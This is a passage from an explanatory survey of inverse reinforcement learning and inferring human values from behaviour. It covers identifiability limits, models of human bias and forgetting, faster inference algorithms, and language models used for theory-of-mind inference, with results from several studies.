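| Condition on choice probabilities | Strong log-concavity | None for errors in γ or the transition probabilities, beyond properties shared by the standard models |
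| Measure of error | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how policies rank |
| What a guarantee must cover | The true reward function, averaged over possible data | Every reward function the person might have |

The two nearly indifferent walkers show how both papers can be right. Their reward functions differ by 0.02 points, which is a tiny error by the first measure but the largest possible error by the second, because the order of the options is reversed. Skalse and Abate criticise the first measure because two reward functions can be far apart and still rank every policy identically, for example when one is a large multiple of the other.

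The assumption that only one reward function fits the behaviour may matter most. Hong and colleagues make it because they see ambiguity as separate from misspecification. But the corner example shows that the two can interact, since a wrong γ changes which reward functions the observer considers equivalent. Hong and colleagues also offer no guarantee for new environments, because in some of them a small error in the rewards causes a large difference in performance.

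The log-concavity assumption is hard to check for real people. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task that violates it, but they found that many natural biases satisfy it. Skalse and Abate object that this doesn't show whether the assumption usually holds. An engineer with a few unknown parameters and a good idea of their range has some reason to expect that a better model will give better answers, but someone trying to infer a person's values in general has much less reason to expect this.

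### When irrational behaviour helps

According to Hong and colleagues, *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that an observer who knows which bias a person has can learn more from that person than from someone who acts optimally. Chan and colleagues represented biases as changes to the formula that a planner uses to calculate action values.

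For example, suppose the café is worth 10 points, and the walker books a table there but stops for a doughnut on the way. If the observer knows that the walker discounts hyperbolically with a k of 1, and that the walker doesn't foresee the temptation, the doughnut must be worth between about 3.3 and 7.1 points, as in the earlier calculation. The walker wouldn't have stopped for a doughnut worth less, or booked the table if the doughnut were worth more. A perfectly rational walker would have gone straight to the café, and the observer would have learned only the most that the doughnut could be worth.

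Behaviour can mislead an observer who uses the wrong model of the person. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the original guess about their values.

### What unlimited computing would change

A much faster computer would let an observer replace the Boltzmann formula with detailed planners, and sampling with exact calculation. This would remove approximation errors. But an observer that calculated the first model of Alice exactly would still conclude after six days that she doesn't care about her paper. An observer with unlimited computing power might therefore try every possible combination of planner and reward function and choose the simplest one that fits the behaviour.

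Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't work. Their theorem assumes that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. To keep things simple, suppose that the policy involves no randomness. At least three combinations then fit it perfectly:

1. The reward function gives 1 point for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The planner picks the action with the highest reward. This person is fully rational and never makes a mistake.
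2. The reward function takes away 1 point for whatever the person does and gives 0 for anything else. The planner picks the action with the lowest reward. This person always acts against their own wishes.
3. The reward function gives 0 for everything, and the planner ignores it and simply lists what the person does. This person doesn't want anything.

An assistant that accepted the first combination would help the walker buy more doughnuts. One that accepted the second would try to stop the walker from buying them, and one that accepted the third would have no reason to do either.

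A preference for simple explanations does not rule out these three combinations, although they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces the person's policy. If a planner and reward function fit the person, running the planner on the reward function produces that policy, so no program for a combination that fits can be much shorter than K. But adding a few lines to the program of length K turns it into any of the three combinations, so they are about as simple as a correct explanation of the behaviour can be.

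The true planner and reward function have to fit the person's policy, so they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are probably more complex, because they also specify which of the person's actions were mistakes, information the policy doesn't contain.

There is a loophole, because the number of lines needed depends on the programming language. In a language with built-in commands for human temptation and forgetting, the true combination of planner and rewards might be the shortest. But its designer would already have to know about temptation and forgetting. Even then, one could reverse the sign of every reward in the true combination and add an instruction for the planner to reverse them back. The result would fit just as well and be only slightly longer.

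The theorem shows that simplicity isn't enough, but not how much more an observer needs. A weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the second and third combinations. To rule out the first, in which everything the person does is right, the observer also has to assume something about the kinds of mistakes people make.

### Why more data doesn't settle it either

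Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in 2015 in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after making any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem because it removes the difficulties of collecting and processing data, and he argued that it was still unsolved.

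The remaining difficulty is modelling mistakes. Researchers can normally improve a model by comparing its predictions with what people do, but the table already predicts everything perfectly, so a model that separates values from mistakes can't predict any better. The table is enough for an assistant that only has to imitate the walker, but an assistant meant to help the walker choose better also needs to know which stops at the doughnut shop were mistakes, and the table doesn't include that information.

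The table would include what the walker would say if asked about regrets. This is useful evidence, but the observer would still have to decide how much weight to give the walker's words compared with the walker's purchases. The observer can't settle that with more computing power, because words and purchases are both things the walker does.

### Learning biases from data

An observer could try to learn biases instead of specifying them by hand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to model how simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness planned their moves in small grid worlds.

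They tried two ways to resolve the ambiguity. In the first, the observer knows the reward function for some tasks. The network learns from those tasks how the person turns rewards into actions, and the observer uses the network to infer the rewards in the other tasks. Known rewards make the second of the three combinations above easy to reject. If the observer knows that the walker is trying to reach the café and the walker goes there, the walker isn't acting against their own wishes.

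The second way doesn't need known rewards, but it assumes the person is close to optimal. The network starts as a nearly perfect planner, and training then adjusts both the planner and the rewards to fit the person's behaviour. Starting there makes training less likely to produce a planner that reverses or ignores the rewards. The inferred rewards could still be wrong if the person's biases are strong, since someone who plans almost perfectly would eat a doughnut every day only if they liked doughnuts.

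Learning the planner could give better answers than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. Hong and colleagues summarise the work as concluding that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge.

More computing power could help with part of this, because a larger network trained for longer might approximate planning better. It wouldn't supply tasks with known rewards. Researchers can create such tasks by telling people what to aim for in a game, but they then have to assume that people plan the same way elsewhere. The gem-collecting study described earlier found that people look further ahead on some problems than on others, which suggests this isn't always true.

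### Discounting and sets of possible rewards

Even a correct and fully specified model of a person's bias can leave their values ambiguous. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, December 2024) shows that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally doesn't contain enough information to find the best policy for them.

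For example, suppose an observer sees the walker only at the doughnut shop's door, two minutes from the café, and knows that k is 1 and beta is 1. How often the walker stops depends on the doughnut's value minus one third of the café's value. This difference is 2.67 if the doughnut is worth 6 and the café 10, and also if the doughnut is worth 3 and the café 1. Both walkers stop about 94% of the time. But four minutes earlier, the first would have chosen the café and the second the doughnut, so an assistant that suggests a street without a doughnut shop would help the first walker and annoy the second.

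When several reward functions fit the evidence, the observer can keep all of them, which researchers call the *feasible reward set*, instead of choosing one. The assistant can then act when the same action is best under all of these reward functions and look for more evidence when it isn't. Akgün and Gerasimou's 2026 study of limited attention similarly lists all the remaining explanations of a person's choices.

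A change of environment can make the set smaller. If the doughnut shop moves next door to the café, so that neither involves any delay, the first walker will choose a doughnut on about 2% of trips and the second on about 88%. The observer can then work out both values from the two sets of choices. Villin and colleagues' 2026 method selects environments for a similar purpose, although it assumes that people follow the Boltzmann formula. The doughnut example also assumes that the observer knows k. If k is unknown, the observer needs to see the walker's choices with at least one more length of delay, and has to assume that the walker discounts hyperbolically in all three places.

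## How far have faster inference algorithms brought the cost down?

Computing power can't replace missing assumptions, but an observer with a reasonable model of the person still needs enough of it to run the model. Exact inverse planning takes up to G × B × T rounds of search, where G is the number of goals, B is the planning effort and T is the number of observed steps. Most of the faster algorithms avoid part of this work by making assumptions about how people think.

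### Planning only as far as the person has planned

Standard Bayesian IRL works out what to do in every state, for every goal, before the person has moved. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by assuming that the person plans only a few moves at a time, carries them out, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

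The imagined person plans with a version of A* search, which scores each situation it could explore next by

f = c + h

where c is the cost of getting there and h is an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A* always explores the situation with the lowest f. Here the person picks one with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ sets how random the search is, so the person sometimes follows a worse lead. A random budget limits how many situations the person explores, with an average of 38 under the settings in the main tests. When the budget runs out, the person heads for the last situation considered.

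The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), is a particle filter. Each particle is a hypothetical person with a goal and a partial plan.

1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior and leave its plan empty.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether each particle's plan already covers this moment. If it does, take the next action from the plan. If it doesn't, draw a new budget and extend the plan.
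3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given where that particle's imagined person now is.
4. If a few particles hold nearly all the weight, drop unlikely particles and copy likely ones.
5. To keep the particles varied, propose a new goal for some of them, or a new plan from about the point where the imagined path left the observed one.
6. Add up the weights of the particles that share a goal to get that goal's probability.

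At any moment most particles still have a plan to follow, so step 2 calls the planner for only a few. The model can also account for an agent's failure, because a short search may produce a plan that leads to a dead end.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL on four tasks. In one, a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. In another, somebody collects keys to unlock doors and reach one of three gems. The others were Block Words, with only five possible words, and a computer security task in which an intruder attacks up to ten servers. The accuracies below were measured three quarters of the way through each path.

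| Task | Possible goals | Seconds per action: SIPS | Seconds per action: Bayesian IRL | Right goal ranked first: SIPS | Right goal ranked first: Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 2.55 | 0.16 | 67% | 92% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.86 | 154 | 74% | 33% |
| Block Words | 5 | 4.15 | 63.6 | 91% | 56% |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 28.0 | 1,069 | 87% | 5% |

The taxi world has only 125 states, so planning for all of them is easy, and the older method, Bayesian IRL, was faster and more accurate than SIPS there. In the other three worlds, SIPS was between 15 and 180 times faster. Bayesian IRL did no better than random guessing in two of those three because it hadn't finished planning after 250,000 updates to its estimates of how good each state was.

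Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave Bayesian IRL a list of the states the person would visit, so that its computation could be focused on those. This version ranked the right goal first in 80%, 96% and 100% of cases in the three larger tasks, better than SIPS at the same point, and was faster than SIPS in two of them. An observer watching live couldn't have such a list, but the result suggests that Bayesian IRL without the list failed mainly because it used its computation on irrelevant states.

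Bayesian IRL does nearly all its computation in advance. In the gem maze, it took 55 minutes to prepare and then 0.12 seconds per action, while SIPS took 3.3 seconds to prepare and 0.70 seconds per action. An observer who watched many people in the same maze could do the 55-minute preparation once and reuse it for all of them.

Most of the paths came from simulated people, and the imperfect ones were generated with the same model and settings that SIPS assumes. When the simulated players of Block Words used a cruder estimate of the remaining distance, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. In a pilot with five real people, who produced 30 paths each, SIPS ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% in Block Words. These results are encouraging, but five people are too few to show how well SIPS would work in general.

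The computation SIPS needs also grows with the number of possible goals, because these tests used ten particles for each one. Each extra wish a person may have doubles the number of combinations, so seven extra wishes multiply it by 128, enough to cancel a hundredfold reduction in computation.

### Proposing goals instead of listing them

The sampling algorithm that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested in 2024 avoids planning for all 807 words in Block Words. It completes the letters already stacked, using statistics about which letters tend to follow which. If somebody has stacked "ink", it may suggest "pink".

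After each move, the algorithm proposes N words in this way and runs a planner for those words and the ones it has kept. Each newly proposed word gets the weight

P(word, plans, actions) / Q(word)

where P is the joint probability under the model of the person and Q is the probability that the cue would suggest the word. Dividing by Q prevents a word from gaining weight just because the cue often suggests it. If the next move puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" loses most of its weight, because someone spelling it would have no reason to do that. The algorithm then resamples the words down to N.

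On a laptop, exact inference took 7.3 seconds per move and the algorithm with N = 2 took 0.08 seconds, about 90 times less. With a more thorough planner, the times were 38 seconds and 0.32 seconds. The cue alone, without any planning, took less than a thousandth of a second.

The average probability that each method gave to the right word was 0.15 for exact inference, 0.18 for the sampling algorithm and 0.15 for the cue alone. With the thorough planner, exact inference and sampling with N = 2 both scored 0.19. These results don't show that sampling gives better probabilities, because the measure favours methods that concentrate probability on a few words. Suppose three words have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An observer who reports these probabilities gives the right word 0.38 on average, while one who puts all the probability on the first word scores 0.5.

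Single runs with N = 2 are also unreliable, since the probability of the right word had a standard deviation of 0.22 across runs. Raising N to 20 reduced this to 0.07, and inference still took less than half a second per move.

The bigger risk is that the cue never suggests the right goal. In a scenario where the word was "chump", the first letters suggested "jump" and "hump", and both the people and the small-sample algorithm mostly missed the answer until the last move. Exact inference gave it a noticeable probability earlier because its list included every word. An observer who interprets the walker's trip using common goals would have the same difficulty if the walker were visiting the doughnut shop for an unusual reason, such as returning a lost umbrella.

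### Reading many planning depths from one search

Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and give the best answer found so far, to reduce the work of testing many planning depths. A search that looks 20 steps ahead first looks one step ahead, then two, and so on. If the observer saves the result of each round, one search shows what people with 20 different planning depths would do. Running a separate search for each depth would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 rounds instead of 20.

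The likelihood of an action a in state s is then

P(a | s, R) = Σ P(b) π(a | s, R, f_b)

Here b is the number of rounds the person thinks for (their budget), and f_b is the state of the search after b rounds. The policy π gives the probability of each action for someone who stops at that point. The gem-collecting example, with eight possible depths on each of ten problems, would take ten searches for each reward function instead of 80. The observer still has to search again for each new reward function, and the person's thinking has to resemble the chosen search algorithm.

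Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people walking through mazes with five exits of unknown value. Each simulated person had a budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the next moves, compared with 20% for Boltzmann rationality and 16% for a model that assumed a budget of 20 for everyone. The conditions were ideal because the observer used the same model that had generated the behaviour. The researchers suggest that the remaining prediction errors came from wrongly inferred exit values, which are what value inference aims to find.

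The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes one of three colours and another tries to pick it. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a better match for "purple". To do this, the speaker has to think about how the listener will interpret the word, and the listener can in turn think about the speaker. The budget is the number of steps of this reasoning.

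With a separate budget distribution for each level of player skill, the model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for a version with a Boltzmann parameter. When the budgets depended on the difficulty of the round instead, the model did worse than the Boltzmann version, at 82.7% against 83.5%. A model that interpreted every word literally scored 83.3%. The inferred budgets were plausible, since weaker players seemed to speak literally and stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener, but inferring the budgets hardly helped to identify what speakers meant.

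In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The model correctly predicted about 44.2% of human moves, 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points better than an existing method that adjusts how the search explores. Inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win and learned the value of each position from a separate set of about six million moves, so this test involved inferring how people think but not what they want.

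### Sampling rewards without planning again

PolicyWalk has to work out how each change to the rewards affects the best behaviour. ValueWalk, the alternative that Bajgar and colleagues proposed, avoids this by rearranging the formula for action values:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the highest action value in state s′. Suppose the sampler proposes that walking on past the doughnut shop has an action value of 7 and that arriving at the café is worth 10. With γ set to 1, the reward for the walk itself is 7 − 10 = −3. Getting from −3 to 7 requires planning the rest of the trip, but getting from 7 to −3 takes one subtraction. The Boltzmann likelihood also uses action values, so the sampler already has what it needs to score the proposal.

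This shortcut depends on the formula, which assumes that the person will act optimally from the next step on. A walker who gives in to temptation doesn't, so modelling temptation would require a different relation between values and rewards. The sampler also has to track a number for every state and action, which is impractical with millions of states.

### Looking only a short way ahead on large maps

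Road networks are a natural setting for models that plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Barnes and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to Google Maps in 2024. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model that looked ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with an unlimited horizon.

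On a regular grid of streets, only 221 junctions lie within ten blocks of a traveller, however large the city is. A model that plans ten steps ahead needs to consider only those junctions, while one with no horizon may have to evaluate every junction on the map. The ten-step horizon moves forward with the traveller, so the model can cover a long trip. But to identify which of two roads leads to a destination an hour away, it also needs an estimate of what lies beyond the tenth step that takes less computation than full planning.

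This is the largest application here, and it suggests that reducing planning effort need not make predictions worse. It doesn't show that travellers think ten steps ahead, or that the inferred rewards are what they care about. The model also uses the same horizon for everyone.

### Inferring how much a person forgets

*More Than Irrational* tests its method for agents with faulty memories in a T-shaped maze. A simulated person can look at an object in a room at the bottom of the T, and then has to walk to the arm that contains the same object. At every step, each memory of having seen the object disappears with probability θ.

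With perfect memory, the person looks once and goes straight to the right arm. At θ = 0.4, they look for longer to collect more memories, and at θ = 0.7, they walk back to check again. At θ = 1, they guess without looking.

To infer the forgetting rate θ, the observer uses one particle filter inside another. Each outer particle is a possible value of θ, with its own set of inner particles representing what the person may remember. After each step, the algorithm randomly removes memories from the inner particles at their outer particle's rate, calculates what the person would believe, and checks how well that belief explains the action they took. A forgetting rate gains weight if its inner particles explain the action well.

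Exact inference takes computation proportional to |S|^t × t!, where |S| is the number of states and t is the number of steps. With ten states and ten steps, this is more than 10^16. Each particle filter update takes computation proportional to the number of particles, the number of states and t, so the filter can update its estimates as the person acts.

In simulations covering forgetting rates from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, the error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. After 100 steps, the error averaged about 0.009. A simulated assistant given these estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and to tell very forgetful people which way to go.

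The algorithm is fast partly because much of the computation happens beforehand. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train 11 policies, one for each forgetting rate. They assumed that the observer knew the person's reward function, the layout of the maze and how memories fade. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, the same approach would need 11,000 policies. So far the method has recovered a memory limit from simulated behaviour, but it has not been used to infer values.

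### Foresight that changes with the situation

Kim and colleagues' method, SC-AIRL, infers rewards from the behaviour of real people whose foresight may vary from moment to moment. It builds on *adversarial IRL*, which trains two networks against each other. A reward network learns to score recorded behaviour higher than the behaviour a policy network generates, while the policy network learns to earn higher scores. Both networks improve a little in each round, so the algorithm doesn't have to find the best policy for one reward function before trying the next.

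SC-AIRL trains four policies for each person, with one shared reward function. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and has its own estimate of later rewards. Once these are trained, another network learns how to mix the four policies in each situation. For example, if a person seems to think less far ahead when a car is close, the network can give more weight to the short-sighted policies in that situation.

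Kim and colleagues tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road with traffic and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of moments at which the person took the action to which the model gave the highest probability. For the pedestrians, accuracy on episodes left out of training rose from 0.549 with standard adversarial IRL to 0.647. For the drivers, it rose from 0.629 to 0.718.

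Foresight that varies with the situation accounts for only part of the improvement. A version that fixed the mix of policies at the start of each episode scored 0.617 for pedestrians and 0.675 for drivers, so changing the mix during an episode contributed about a third of the improvement for pedestrians and half for drivers.

A network that copied people's actions without inferring any rewards had higher top-1 accuracy than SC-AIRL in both tasks, at 0.689 and 0.794. In the second task, highway driving, drivers left the controls alone 79.4% of the time, so always predicting no action would match the network's score and beat SC-AIRL. Top-1 accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the highway model, although SC-AIRL also matched the overall frequency of each action more closely than the standard method did.

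The richer planner changed the predicted actions more clearly than it changed the inferred rewards. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that SC-AIRL and the standard method inferred for each person, and found average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Between repeated runs of the same method, the correlations for pedestrians and drivers were about 0.80 and 0.87 with SC-AIRL, and about 0.85 and 0.83 with the standard method. Changing the planner therefore affected the rewards little more than retraining with the same planner did.

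This agreement could mean that the standard method had already found roughly the right rewards, and that its main weakness was in turning them into actions. But both methods could also be wrong in the same way, because they learned from the same recordings, used similar networks and gave their policies the same extra reward or penalty for how an episode ended. Kim and colleagues don't treat the inferred rewards as a person's true rewards, which are unknown.

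Adding some human limitations to the planner seems to change the inferred values more than adding others. Including temptation in Evans and colleagues' model reversed the inferred preference between doughnuts and the café, but including varying foresight in these road tasks changed the inferred rewards little.

SC-AIRL also takes more computation than the method it improves on, using 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time per round of training. Inferring the rewards of one pedestrian took up to 75 hours on a computer in the researchers' cluster. Running the four policies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total processor time. Even with the extra computation, the inferred change in drivers' foresight near other cars was only weakly reproducible when the researchers repeated the training.

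### Who was tested, and on what

| Method | People | What the test measured | Size of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS | Simulated, plus a pilot with five real people | Finding a known goal | 3 to 20 goals, 125 to about 10^30 states |
| Proposing goals from cues | Scripted players | Finding a known goal | Up to 807 words |
| Latent budgets, mazes | Simulated | Predicting moves and recovering budgets | Five exits |
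| Latent budgets, colours | Real | Finding the colour that the speaker meant | Three colours |
| Latent budgets, chess | Real | Predicting moves, with the goal assumed | Full games of chess |
| Short horizon in Google Maps | Travellers | Predicting routes | Large road networks |
| *More Than Irrational* | Simulated | Recovering a forgetting rate, with the rewards known | One small maze |
| SC-AIRL | 52 and 47 real people | Predicting actions, and agreement with another method's rewards | Two simulated road tasks |

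The clearest reductions in computation, roughly 15- to 180-fold, come from tests where an algorithm infers a person's goal and the researchers already know what it is. Inferring a goal is easier than inferring how much someone values several things and how they would trade one for another. The larger tests with real people mostly measure how well a model predicts their actions.

Researchers could test value inference more directly by paying people different amounts for different outcomes, hiding the amounts from the algorithm, and checking whether it recovers them.

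## Can language models replace an explicit model of the person?

The faster algorithms reduce computing time, but someone still has to list the possible goals and write the planner. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it already contains much information about what people want and how they try to get it. Researchers have used language models in three parts of the Bayesian calculation. So far, this has reduced the work of specifying a model of the person more than it has reduced computing time.

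| What the language model does | How often it runs | What else has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes hypotheses about the person | Once for each situation | A likelihood for each hypothesis and action |
| Supplies the likelihood | Once for each hypothesis and action | Bayes' rule |
| Writes a small model of the person and their surroundings | A few times for each situation | A planner for each hypothesis |

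### Proposing the hypotheses

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to list 20 hypotheses about which of three restaurants a person prefers. Three restaurants can be ranked in only six ways, but the list also included explanations that a ranking can't express, such as choosing whichever restaurant is most convenient.

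The language model supplies both the hypotheses and the likelihoods. At each step, it estimates for each hypothesis how likely the person would be to take each available action if that hypothesis were true. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule. With a separate call for each hypothesis at each step, 20 hypotheses and five decisions take 100 calls.

In one test, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant, gets far enough to see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. The full method gave this explanation a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 11.9% when it reasoned through the problem in a single reply, and 1.2% when it answered directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the full method lowered the probability to 0.3%.

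In another test, which is closer to the doughnut example, a simulated office worker called Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but in three of four scenes she eats something else because she is ill or has little choice. The method gave a combined probability of 37% to the two hypotheses that matched her tastes. Direct prompting gave those two hypotheses 5%, and gave 62% to hypotheses that she likes plain or comforting food.

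Gelpí and colleagues also tested the method on MMToM-QA, a benchmark in which a simulated person searches an apartment for household objects. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. On questions about goals, the method scored 67.5% with GPT-4, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. But when the simulated person had a false belief, the method scored only 46.6%, hardly better than GPT-4's 42.7% and far below people's 76.7%. It did best, at 80.4%, on questions where the simulated person had just updated a belief.

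Proposing 20 hypotheses keeps G small, however many goals are possible. But Bayes' rule can't identify the person's actual goal if it isn't among those hypotheses, and cues that suggest words from their first letters carry the same risk. Gelpí and colleagues add that a language model may propose stereotypes, which the calculation could then reinforce.

### Supplying the likelihood

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. An observer could describe the street, add that the walker wants to eat at the café and believes it is open, and look up the probability of "walks past the doughnut shop". The observer can then use this probability as the likelihood without running a planner.

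Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, did this with Llama 3.1, a family of models from Meta. The largest has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They trained a much smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 simulated videos labelled with the person's goals, beliefs and actions. They then used it to correct the large one:

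P(a) ∝ L(a) × E(a) / N(a)

L(a) is the large model's probability for action a, and N(a) and E(a) are the small model's probabilities for it before and after the extra training. Suppose there are two possible actions, the large model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the extra training raised the small model's probability for one of them from 0.3 to 0.6. The corrected probability of that action is 0.78.

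This method scored 81.3% across all 600 questions in MMToM-QA, which cover beliefs as well as goals. The best earlier method scored 76.7%, and people scored 93.0%. Most of the improvement came from the specialised training. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% without the correction, while the small model scored 75.7% by itself after that training. Correcting a 70-billion-parameter model instead gave 79.4%, so using the largest model, with almost six times as many parameters, added only about two percentage points.

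This approach removes B from the calculation because the work no longer depends on how far ahead the person plans, but each likelihood can take a lot of computing. As a rule of thumb, a model like this performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, it processes. The benchmark's videos show about 36 actions each, so scoring one video under two hypotheses, with 500 tokens per action for each hypothesis, takes about 3 × 10^16 operations. A computer that performs 100 billion operations a second would need more than three days, although storing the results for repeated text could save much of this time. By comparison, exact inference over 807 words in Block Words took 7.3 seconds per move on a laptop.

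The extra training also determines what kind of person the likelihood describes. The same household simulator generated the people in the training videos and the benchmark, so a high score shows that the method can recognise how simulated people pursue simple goals. Zhang and colleagues found similar accuracy, about 80%, when they moved the scenes to settings such as a medieval castle and outer space. This tests whether the method depends on the apartment setting, but not whether it can interpret a person who procrastinates or gives in to temptation.

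### Writing a model for a solver

A language model can also write down the problem and leave the planning to other software. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small Google model that can read images as well as text. It receives the written instructions and pictures from a psychology experiment and produces:

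1. A description of the environment in a standard planning language, with the objects, the possible actions and their effects.
2. A description of the person, with the possible goals, beliefs and costs, and what the person can see.
3. A record of where everything is in each picture.

A solver related to SIPS then performs the inverse planning. It lists every combination of goal, reward, cost and initial belief, finds the shortest paths to the goals, and uses the Boltzmann formula to score the observed actions. It stores these paths so that it doesn't have to repeat searches.

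They compared the results with people's average judgements in two published experiments. In one, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck. In the other, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain and may pick up packages on the way. The table gives the correlations with human judgements. In the third column, Gemini wrote the model but then answered the questions itself. o3 is a larger OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

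| What people judged | Gemini alone | Gemini with its written model, no solver | o3 | Gemini with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Student's preferences | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Value of the packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Cost of the terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

A written model hardly helped Gemini until a solver did the inference. The solver's advantage over o3 was less consistent across five versions of the game with doors, keys and gems. The solver did much better when one key could open several doors (0.75 against 0.52), but o3 did slightly better in two of the other versions.

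The language model's computation here grows with the number of scenes and the detail in the pictures, which it reads one grid square at a time. It may also need several attempts to write code that runs. The planning runs on an ordinary PC, but the solver still checks every hypothesis, and there are 100,000 of them if three packages and two kinds of terrain each have ten possible values.

This method automates much of the work of describing a new environment, but its designers still choose the theory of human error. Gemini's instructions specify a single number for how rational the person is, with a default of 1. Gemini can't add temptation or forgetting, because the solver can't represent them. *AutoToM* (2025) gives the language model more freedom. The method proposes which mental states to include in the model of the person and at which moments, runs the inference, and revises that model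 based on the result.

### Programs without goals

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out goals. Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, such as "walk up until you reach a wall, then walk down". Each program predicts one action at every step. To allow for mistakes, the observer gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the programs that have predicted well so far.

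Most of the computation comes at the start, when the language model writes the programs. After that, a prediction only requires running them. If writing the programs takes 30 seconds and asking a language model directly takes 2 seconds per prediction, the programs are faster overall for more than 15 predictions. Jha and colleagues likewise found that ROTE was slower for a single step but far faster for long sequences.

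In a test with 10 people who acted out simple routines in a small grid world, ROTE correctly predicted their actions several moves ahead 33% of the time, compared with 18% for direct prompting and 16% for AutoToM. There were six possible actions, so the other two methods did about as well as random guessing. All the methods used language models with at most 16 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

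ROTE was strongest on repetitive routines, while human observers were better at predicting goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Jha and colleagues say their work focuses only on predicting actions. A program with the steps "walk to the doughnut shop, buy a doughnut, go home" could predict every trip the walker makes and contain no information about whether the walker wanted to stop.

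### How well do language models predict human errors?

A language model used as a likelihood has built-in assumptions about how people make decisions. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) examined these assumptions in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using 9,831 choices between gambles that had each been answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem might offer $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. Many people would take the $4, even though the other option has a higher *expected value*, or average payoff, of $5.

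"Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are" tested how well five language models from 2024 predict people's choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational, but their correlation with people's choices also fell, to 0.48.

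The study's design partly explains the low correlation with real choices. When a model reasoned, the researchers usually collected one either-or prediction for each problem and compared it with the percentage of people who chose each option, so even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would have a correlation below 1. But the results were similar when they asked the models to estimate the percentage directly. When they told GPT-4o that monkeys were making the choices, its predictions became less rational and moved closer to what people had done.

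The second experiment went in the opposite direction, from choices to preferences. The task was to rank 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Choosing one sweet over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when there is no alternative. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't rank all 47 choices at once, so the language models compared them in pairs. This takes 1,081 comparisons per ranking, and more than 46,000 for the 43 rankings collected from most of the models.

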